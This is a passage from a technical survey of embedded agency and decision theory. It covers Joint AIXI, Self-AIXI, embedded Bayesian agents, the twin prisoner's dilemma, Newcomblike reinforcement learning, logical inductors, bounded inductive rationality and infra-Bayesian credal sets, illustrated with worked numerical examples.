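The agent's own action now affects the weights it gives to its hypotheses. Suppose an agent can press a red or a blue button and gives equal weight to two hypotheses, a good world and a bad world. It presses red with probability 0.9 in the good world and 0.1 in the bad world. The reward is 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad world, whichever button it presses. AIXI would expect a reward of 0.5 from either button. Under the joint model, pressing red raises the probability of the good world to 0.9, while pressing blue lowers it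 to 0.1. The agent therefore presses red, although the button has no effect on the reward.

Researchers commonly assume that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent, but Wyeth (2025) wrote in a short note, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that he could find no solid formal proof of this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) looked for one in a paper with the same title by studying Joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken.

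AIXI's mixture contains a program that copies its input, so Solomonoff's regret bound keeps the mixture's total loss bounded whatever the agent does, and the mixture's forecasts become accurate. Wyeth and Hutter proved that Joint AIXI lacks this guarantee. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability Joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero, and it never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will copy the action.

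Joint AIXI can fail here because its hypotheses must predict the actions too. A hypothesis that copies perfectly still loses weight whenever it predicts the actions badly, and no program can generate the actions in the theorem's sequence.

Normalising Solomonoff's predictions removes the failure. The probabilities they give for the next symbol can add up to less than one, so normalisation divides each by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions.

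Together, the two theorems show that when normalised forecasts converge to 1 and the original ones don't, the original mixture must keep giving weight to the sequence ending, not to a wrong percept. Suppose the mixture gives 0.60 to the copy, 0.01 to the opposite symbol and the remaining 0.39 to the sequence ending. Normalisation raises the forecast for the copy to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

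The negative result also has an important limitation because it assumes the worst case about Joint AIXI's choices. Those choices come from a process outside Joint AIXI's hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about them. But Joint AIXI chooses actions to earn reward, and it may never produce the sequence that misleads it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it learns to act well in ordinary environments.

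They also describe a mixture that avoids the problem without normalisation. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only its probabilities for percepts given actions, and updates the hypotheses' weights using only the percepts. This mixture always gives the observed percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so it learns the copying environment. But its weights no longer respond to the agent's actions, as the joint model was meant to make them do.

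### Learning from one's own choices

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) studies self-prediction for a different reason. AIXI recomputes its whole future plan after every percept, which wastes its earlier computation. The paper's agent, Self-AIXI, also keeps a mixture over the policies it might be following, and updates it from its own actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then behave as this self-model predicts. Each choice can improve on the predicted behaviour, and the agent updates the self-model to predict these improvements.

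For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a longer path that leads to a second choice. The second choice is worth 3 if the agent chooses well and 0 if it doesn't. If the self-model assigns probability 0.4 to choosing well, the agent values the longer path at 1.2. It takes that path, chooses well, and becomes more confident that it will do so again. If the self-model starts at 0.2, the agent values the longer path at only 0.6. It then takes the safe path every time and never observes that it would have chosen well.

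Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two main assumptions. First, the class of policies that Self-AIXI considers must include Self-AIXI's own policy. Second, its expected shortfall from optimal play must not be much larger after actions it avoids than on the path it follows, which rules out the agent stuck on the safe path. They conjecture that the second assumption holds outside some exotic cases. They did not construct a class that satisfies the first, but Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues later showed that reflective oracles provide one. In experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

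Self-AIXI is still dualistic because it keeps its two mixtures separate. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. In the button example, pressing red would change what it believes about its own policy but not what it believes about the payment.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two mixtures into one. Their embedded Bayesian agents hold beliefs about universes, which are complete hypotheses that assign probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

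1. It finds a policy with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs and takes the action that this policy recommends.
2. It observes the percept that follows.
3. It updates the weights of the universes by Bayes' rule, using both the action and the percept as evidence.

The agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as Joint AIXI does. It could instead treat the action as an intervention from outside, which would leave the weights of the universes unchanged. Conditioning fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it also allows new forms of cooperation. The agent must then give every action a positive probability, a requirement they call a grain of uncertainty.

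If the agent's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true universe positive weight, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, including those of its own actions. The proof uses the same theorem on merging opinions as Kalai and Lehrer's. But a grain of truth is harder to secure here, because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior. Changing the prior to include the true universe may therefore change the agent's behaviour, and so change the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles, and also with a similar construction of their own.

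Beliefs about whole universes can capture similarities between the agent and others. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives much more weight to the universe with two copies.

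Such a prior also improves the guarantee on predictions. In the universe with two copies, Solomonoff's bound limits the agent's total loss to about 1,000 bits, compared with about 2,000 for an agent that models itself and the other separately. These are upper limits, so the actual losses may be equal. But Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, averaged over the prior, the joint model predicts at least as well as the separate ones. If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, the embedded agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one.

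### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent's beliefs about similar agents can change its best action. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Its payoffs are as follows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

An agent using causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's, and defecting yields 1 more whatever the other player does, so the agent defects. An agent using evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken that action. If it knows that its opponent is a copy of itself, it expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

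The agent may be unsure whether it faces a copy. Let c be the probability that it does, and let q be the probability that an unrelated opponent would cooperate. The expected payoffs are

- 2c + 2q(1 − c) from cooperating, and
- c + (1 + 2q)(1 − c) from defecting.

The expected payoff of cooperating exceeds that of defecting by 2c − 1, so an evidential agent cooperates if c is above ½, whatever it believes about unrelated opponents.

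Meulemans and colleagues let two such agents play repeatedly, with each caring only about the current round. The agents are in fact copies but don't know it. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy. Let m be the probability that an unrelated opponent would have made the same moves so far. Bayes' rule then gives

c = α / (α + (1 − α)m),

which is above ½ when α is greater than m/(1 + m).

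Suppose α is 0.2, a tenth of unrelated opponents would defect forever, and half of the rest stop matching the agent's defections in each round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Probability of a copy, c | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Choice | defect | defect | defect | cooperate |

After three rounds of mutual defection, each agent concludes that the other is probably a copy, and they cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is 0.05 instead, c never rises above 0.35 and they defect forever. The agents are copies in both cases, so whether they end up with 2 or 1 per round depends only on the prior.

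Meulemans and colleagues call both outcomes subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs, which it conditions on its own actions, and those beliefs match how the players actually behave. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games. If the agents treat their own policies as independent of the others', the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's convergence to a Nash equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

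As in Kalai and Lehrer's theory, false beliefs about actions that nobody takes can persist. For example, two unrelated agents could cooperate forever because each wrongly believes that if it defected, the other would defect in the same round. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, in which all players share one distribution over possible universes and use it to predict what would follow a deviation. This removes disagreements between the players, but the shared distribution can still be wrong.

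### Beliefs about actions never taken

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can reach a false expectation about an action by valid reasoning. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and its world's, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10.

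Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5.

1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
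3. Therefore, if P is provable, it is true. The agent's proof system can itself establish this by following the first two steps.
4. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then it can prove the statement. So a proof of P exists, and the agent finds it.

Searching longer doesn't help, because a longer search is what finds the misleading proof. A different agent could look for the shortest proofs first and act on whatever it found. It would take the $10 here, but in a world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may again be misleading.

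Agents that use probabilities have a similar difficulty. If an agent is certain that it will take the $5, the expected value of taking the $10 is undefined, because conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero. A little uncertainty makes the value defined but not necessarily reasonable. Suppose the agent believes that it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would lose the money 70 percent of the time. It expects $3 from taking the $10, so it keeps taking the $5. Like the agent with a dogmatic prior, it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. The grain of uncertainty in Meulemans and colleagues' theory doesn't exclude such beliefs.

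Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally supplies the missing evidence, provided that similar choices recur and the agent can't predict when it will experiment. But the results can be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might be profitable because the interviewer can't foresee it or might overlook it, but nobody would hire an applicant with a policy of stealing. The applicant needs to know the value of such a policy, which it can't learn from occasional random thefts.

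### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what standard learning algorithms do in such cases. One example is a self-driving car that tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so careful driving looks best. Once many such cars are on the road and other drivers know that the cars always give way, some drivers cut them off, and careful driving works less well than in the test.

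In a Newcomblike environment, the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In one version, a transparent box contains 5 and a closed box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has already put 10 in the closed box with probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box.

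| p | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 15 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the closed box. But a policy that takes only the closed box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is to always take only the closed box.

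A policy is ratifiable if every action the agent takes under it has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy could get 15 by taking both. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5. Ratifiable policies are the counterpart of performatively stable models.

Value-based learners estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if the estimates become accurate and the learner's policy converges, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would move towards it. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that starts out equally likely to take one box or both learns that taking both gives more reward, takes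 both more often, and ends up with half the reward it could have had.

A learner that stops exploring only has to satisfy a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. Such a learner can settle on taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but only because it no longer tries taking both.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the transitions between states depend continuously on the policy. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, as does the proof that reflective oracles exist. But a learner may not reach one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent must choose between two cities, and Death, who knows the agent's policy, goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Escaping is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with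 probability one half, which is also the best policy. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy cannot converge.

Softmax learners, which give higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates, can learn to randomize between actions. In a variant where an agent that dies in Aleppo still gets 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. Softmax learning pushes the agent away from this policy whenever it gets close, and they proved that with probability 1 the agent's policy never converges.

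They suggest that a learner could instead estimate the reward of each whole policy, which would avoid the problem in principle. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Evaluating whole policies may be difficult in practice because there are far more policies than actions.

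### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists object that evidential agents confuse producing good news with producing good results. In the button example, if pressing red reduced the reward by 0.3, the agent would still expect 0.6 from red and only 0.1 from blue in the first round. It would therefore press red, even though the button has no other effect.

An evidential decision theorist can reply that the agent in this example has a false model of itself. Its hypotheses imply that it usually presses blue in the bad world, but if it reasons this way, it presses red in both worlds. If it corrects this and gives itself the same probability of pressing red in either world, its choice carries no information about the payment, so it presses blue and saves the 0.3.

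Self-knowledge doesn't remove the correlation between two copies in the same way, because they make the same choice whatever it is. Meulemans and colleagues point out that such similarities have ordinary causes. Several AI systems may come from the same base model, and unrelated agents may arrive at the same solution to a common task. The causal argument for defecting is based on what would happen if one copy changed its choice while the other's stayed fixed. That can't happen if both run the same program on the same input without errors or randomness.

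Causal decision theorists can accept all this and still hold that an agent should consider only what its action causes. In Newcomb's problem, once the predictor has either filled the closed box or left it empty, taking both boxes adds 5 to the payoff. But the two theories agree about which program a designer should write before the predictor examines it. The program causes the predictor's decision, so causal reasoning also favours a program that takes only the closed box. The theories disagree about whether the agent should follow that program once the prediction is fixed.

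Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends that an agent do whatever it would have committed to in advance. An agent that follows it therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Demski and Garrabrant object that this works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. An embedded agent has to think of possibilities that its earlier self never considered, so the earlier self doesn't know enough to make every decision in advance.

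## Predicting one's own beliefs with limited computation

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe learn to predict their own actions, but they rely on a reflective oracle or a similar device. An ordinary program with limited time can be unsure what it will do, even if it has its own source code, because it hasn't finished the calculation. Probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from any true statement of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

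### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker requirement that a program can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of $0.70 on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 0.7 that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

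Traders are programs that bet against these prices. Each day, a trader specifies how many shares it would buy or sell at every possible price. Its running time on day n must be polynomial in n, and its orders must change continuously with the prices.

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some assignment of truth values that agrees with everything proved so far. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover lists the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50. By day 100 it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing.

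A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits. This is a form of online learning in which traders replace rival predictors. A regret bound limits how far a learner can fall behind any predictor in its pool, and a logical inductor similarly loses only a bounded amount to any trader whose risk is bounded.

The price of every sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a high one. Prices also reflect patterns long before the sentences are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the nth sentence is the claim that it does so on input n. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even if running the program to check it would take far longer than n days. If the traders can find no pattern, the price approaches the overall frequency of true sentences. For claims that a very distant digit of π is a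 7, the price approaches 0.1, provided those digits are hard to predict.

### Finding the day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could make the trader lose more than that budget. It then adds the orders together as if they came from one combined trader, including more traders each day. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so the algorithm only has to prevent the combined trader from making large gains.

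Suppose two traders trade shares in one sentence. At price p, the first buys 3(0.9 − p) shares and the second buys 0.5 − p, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy 3.2 − 4p shares, which is zero at p = 0.8. At that price the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so the market neither gains nor loses whether the sentence is true or false. The price is an average of 0.9 and 0.5, weighted by how much each trader's order changes with the price.

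With many sentences, the orders for one may depend on the prices of the others. The proof uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't profit, whichever sentences are true.

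The algorithm can't always find this fixed point exactly, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. These gains total less than $1. Defensive forecasting looks for a balanced forecast in a similar way, except that Skeptic bets on a single event in each round.

### Sentences about their own price

Since the market is a program, mathematical sentences can describe its prices. A method of Kurt Gödel's gives a sentence for each day n that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below p. Setting p = 0.5 recreates the contrary environment.

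Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if the nth sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below p, that price converges to p. Suppose p is 0.8 and the price fell below 0.75 on infinitely many days. The sentences for those days would all be true, so a trader could buy a share on one such day, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the sentence, and then buy another. The trader would gain at least $0.25 each time and never have more than one share at risk. If the price instead rose above 0.85 infinitely often, those sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. The same argument works for any gap, however small, so the price must approach 0.8.

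The traders in this argument have to change their orders continuously as the price changes, for instance by buying nothing at 0.78, a full share at 0.75, and a fraction of a share in between. If a trader could buy at every price below 0.8 and sell at every other price, no price would balance its orders. Requiring continuity in effect means that traders see prices with only finite precision.

The price therefore ends up so close to 0.8 that traders can't tell which side it is on. If it fell just below 0.8 on 95 percent of days, buying a share every day would earn about $0.15 on average, so the fraction of true sentences must keep returning to about 80 percent.

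A reflective oracle handles a similar paradox by answering at random with the right probability. The market algorithm is deterministic, but its prices fall just above or just below 0.8 in a pattern that looks random to every trader. This works only because the market has more computing time than the traders. A trader that could calculate the day's exact price in polynomial time could determine whether the sentence was true and place the right order without reacting to the price. So no logical inductor runs in polynomial time.

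### Self-knowledge and calibration

A logical inductor also learns what its own prices are. Consider a sequence of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time, one for each day, together with the claim that the price of today's sentence lies between a and b. Choose a margin δ that shrinks to zero over time, at a rate that is also easy to compute. Then there is an error ε, also shrinking to zero, such that

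- if the price lies between a and b by more than δ, the claim has a price above 1 − ε;
- if the price lies outside that range by more than δ, the claim has a price below ε.

The theorem guarantees nothing when a sentence's price is within δ of a or b, and a sentence about its own price has a price in this range.

Similar results hold for future prices. In the long run, today's price for the nth sentence matches today's expectation of its price on a chosen later day. A logical inductor also trusts its later prices, in the sense that its current probability for a sentence, conditional on the sentence's future price being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. This holds only if the condition is slightly blurred. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its price next year is below 0.5. Its probability is near 0 conditional on that price being exactly 0.5, since the sentence would then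 be false, but about 0.5 conditional only on the price being extremely close to 0.5.

The calibration theorem applies to sentences that can eventually be proved or disproved. Suppose a sequence of them can be generated efficiently, and infinitely many have a probability between a and b on their day, again with slightly blurred limits. Then the fraction of these that is true comes arbitrarily close to the range from a to b infinitely often, and if it converges, its limit is in that range.

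The second case can look very bad for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where the sentences in each group are all true or all false depending on one distant digit of π. A price of 0.5 is sensible for each sentence, but if only the fourth group is true, the fraction of true sentences so far is 0 after three groups, 90 percent after four and 9 percent after five. The average error is guaranteed to approach zero only on sentences spaced far enough apart that a fast program can check each one before the market has to price the next.

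### Guarantees without dates

None of these theorems bounds how long the market takes to learn a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

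The algorithm's search for prices is slow. With only ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^20 possible price lists. For each list it tries, the algorithm may have to calculate the combined trader's gain under 1,024 assignments of truth values. The numbers of sentences and traders also grow without limit.

### Several prices that would each come true

A sentence that is true only if its price is low has one stable price. The forum discussion *logical inductors in multistable situations* considers the opposite case, in which expectations are self-fulfilling. Suppose a quantity equals 1 if the market's expectation of it today is above ½, and 0 if it is below ½. Expectations of 1 and 0 would both come true. The discussion also counts the balance point, ½, as a possible answer.

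No trader can make unlimited money from any of these values, so the criterion doesn't rule any of them out. A reply in the discussion explains that different logical inductors give different answers. For the published algorithm, the answer depends on the weights it assigns to the programs behind the traders. The same would be true of the bank with three correct forecasts, so the choice of weights could decide whether the bank survives.

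### Choosing actions by their prices

An agent could use a logical inductor to estimate the reward from each action and take the best one. The estimates come from conditional bets, which lapse unless the agent takes that action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that such an agent can fail the five-and-ten problem forever, taking a $5 bill when it could have a $10 bill. Suppose one trader holds most of the wealth in the inductor's market and bets that taking the $10 would bring a very low reward. The agent then takes the $5 and the bet lapses, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day.

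The usual remedy is for the agent to explore at random occasionally. The trader then loses money whenever the agent tries the $10, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time. But exploring can lead the agent into traps. In comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), a post he wrote with Demski, Garrabrant suggests that an agent could instead learn from simulated worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. He adds that this works only if the environment doesn't react to what the agent does in those other worlds.

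Exploration also gives misleading results when someone predicts the agent. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the predicted probability that it takes the $5. The predictor knows the agent's habits but not when it will explore. Each day's prediction is fixed before the agent chooses, so taking the $10 always brings $5 more. An agent that explores learns this and eventually takes the $10 about 99 percent of the time, for an average of about $11. If it took the $5 that often, it would average about $104.

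For the same reason, Garrabrant expects such an agent to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't foresee a random defection, so the agent benefits from it. The agent then defects more often, and the opponent learns to expect it.

A stronger opponent can exploit the difference between planned and random moves. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers a version of matching pennies in which a logical inductor wins if the coins differ and gets a tiny consolation prize if both show heads. Its opponent can compute which move the inductor will consider best, but can't predict its random exploration, which becomes rarer over time. The inductor settles on heads for the consolation prize, because it can win only on the rare days when it explores, whereas in equilibrium both players would randomise almost evenly.

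The outcome is better when the inductors are of similar strength. If each comes to believe that its own move reveals nothing about the others' moves, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player, knowing only its own upcoming move, would gain by changing it.

### Bounded inductive rationality

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid asking what reward an untaken action would have brought. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each competing hypothesis also gives a recommended option and a predicted reward.

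1. It does not overestimate: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. It has grounds for every rejection. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. Over the tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The theory can handle a choice that an all-knowing agent can't make consistently. Option A gives a reward of ½. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option. Under the theory, a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of ½ is always right, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at ½ or more.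 Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must be at least ½. B gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent must choose A in nearly every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance each round, which in one version is 1/(ni²) in round n for the ith hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's allowances shrink over time but add up to infinity, so even one with a poor record can eventually afford another test.

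Suppose the first hypothesis recommends B and promises 1, and the second recommends A and promises ½. The first receives a total allowance of about 14.4 over a million rounds. After the first few rounds, it pays at least ½ for each test and gets nothing back, so it wins fewer than 30 times.

The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. A diagonal argument like Putnam's shows that some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent were only as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis.

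If an option is easy to identify and yields at least some easily computed reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will reach at least the average of those amounts. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who foresees every choice, the agent therefore learns to take only the closed box. The result doesn't apply to a predictor who knows only how often the agent takes only the closed box, because doing so yields little if the agent rarely does it.

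An agent could also handle the choice between A and B by randomising and keeping its regret low. Oesterheld and colleagues object to making low regret a requirement of rationality. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 0.25 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always chooses the second has no regret but earns only 0.25.

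When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, their play can come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each more than 1 on average, including permanent cooperation. In the proof, a shared random signal selects a few rounds in which one agent tests its hypotheses while the other defects, so every test of defection gives a disappointing result. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because another pair of agents could meet the same conditions and almost always defect.

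The theory considers only the reward in the current round, so it does not protect an agent from traps. Like a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, an agent that follows the theory may have to keep testing a fatal action, in this case because some hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for it.

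## Learning when the true environment is outside the model

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, but an embedded learner can rarely count on this. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which opens Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, calls the problem irreflexivity, meaning that an agent can't specify a hypothesis that needs more computation than the agent has.

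In a comment on that post, a reader objects that a learner can sometimes identify a true hypothesis without being able to compute its predictions. Suppose a learner may ask about any network and receives a number. Under one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. Under the other, it is the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can find out which hypothesis is true by asking about a network of n points in which every pair is linked. The answer is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived. She finds it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

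### How a mixture of wrong hypotheses behaves

Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and that it lands heads with probability 0.1. In fact the tosses come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 hypothesis by 9, and each tail divides them by 9.

| After a run of | 1 head | 2 tails | 4 heads | 8 tails | 16 heads |
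|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads minus tails so far | 1 | −1 | 3 | −5 | 11 |
| Weight on "mostly heads" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.00002 | almost 1 |

The learner is most confident at the end of a run, just before the outcome changes, and it then needs about a third of the next run to adjust. Its squared loss is about 0.81 per toss during that third and 0.01 during the rest, so its long-run average is about 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. Considering every possible bias of the coin, as Laplace's rule of succession does, doesn't solve the problem. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the same runs to show that the rule's forecasts keep swinging too. At the end of each long run, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to that run's outcome, just before the outcome switches.

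The weights can also settle on the less useful hypothesis, because Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on everything it predicts, including things that don't affect the reward. Suppose the environment produces a sequence of bits, and the agent's reward depends only on how well it guesses the even-numbered ones. Each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.1, and each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.2. Hypothesis A assigns the right probability to the even bits but gives each odd bit a 0.9 probability of being 1. Hypothesis B treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Under logarithmic loss, A loses about 3.16 bits per pair on average and B loses 2, so after ten pairs B typically has about 3,000 times A's weight. The agent then regards the even bits as unpredictable, although A would have let it guess 90 percent of them correctly.

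### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy proposed a remedy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Their agent looks for properties of the world that it can exploit, such as "every other bit is a 0", rather than a complete description of the world. Each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains every average of its members) and closed (it contains their limits). These sets have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Infra-Bayesianism combines credal sets with reinforcement learning theory.

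The agent values a plan by its lowest expected reward over the set Ψ,

E_Ψ[reward] = the minimum of E_μ[reward] over all distributions μ in Ψ,

and chooses the plan for which this minimum is highest.

In the example with bits, the useful hypothesis contains every distribution under which each even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 0.9, whatever came before it. Formally, μ(h followed by 0) = 0.9 μ(h) for each record h that ends just before an even-numbered bit. The odd-numbered bits may follow any rule. Suppose the agent can either decline to bet on a bit or bet on it, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Betting on 0 for an even bit has an expected reward of 0.8 under every distribution in the set. For an odd bit, the set always contains a distribution under which the planned bet loses, so the agent declines. Its expected reward is 0.8 per pair of bits, even if a rival running a copy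 of the agent's program chooses the odd bits.

On the podcast AXRP (2022), the host Daniel Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging the set back into a single distribution. Part of her answer was that an average is hard to define when the space has infinitely many dimensions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to give a more practical reason not to average.

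In this game, a predictor has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and asks the player one of them. The player can refuse to bet, or answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. The predictor knows both correct answers and what the player would say, so it asks a question the player would get wrong whenever there is one. The player would be right about both questions with probability ¼, so betting loses $0.475 on average.

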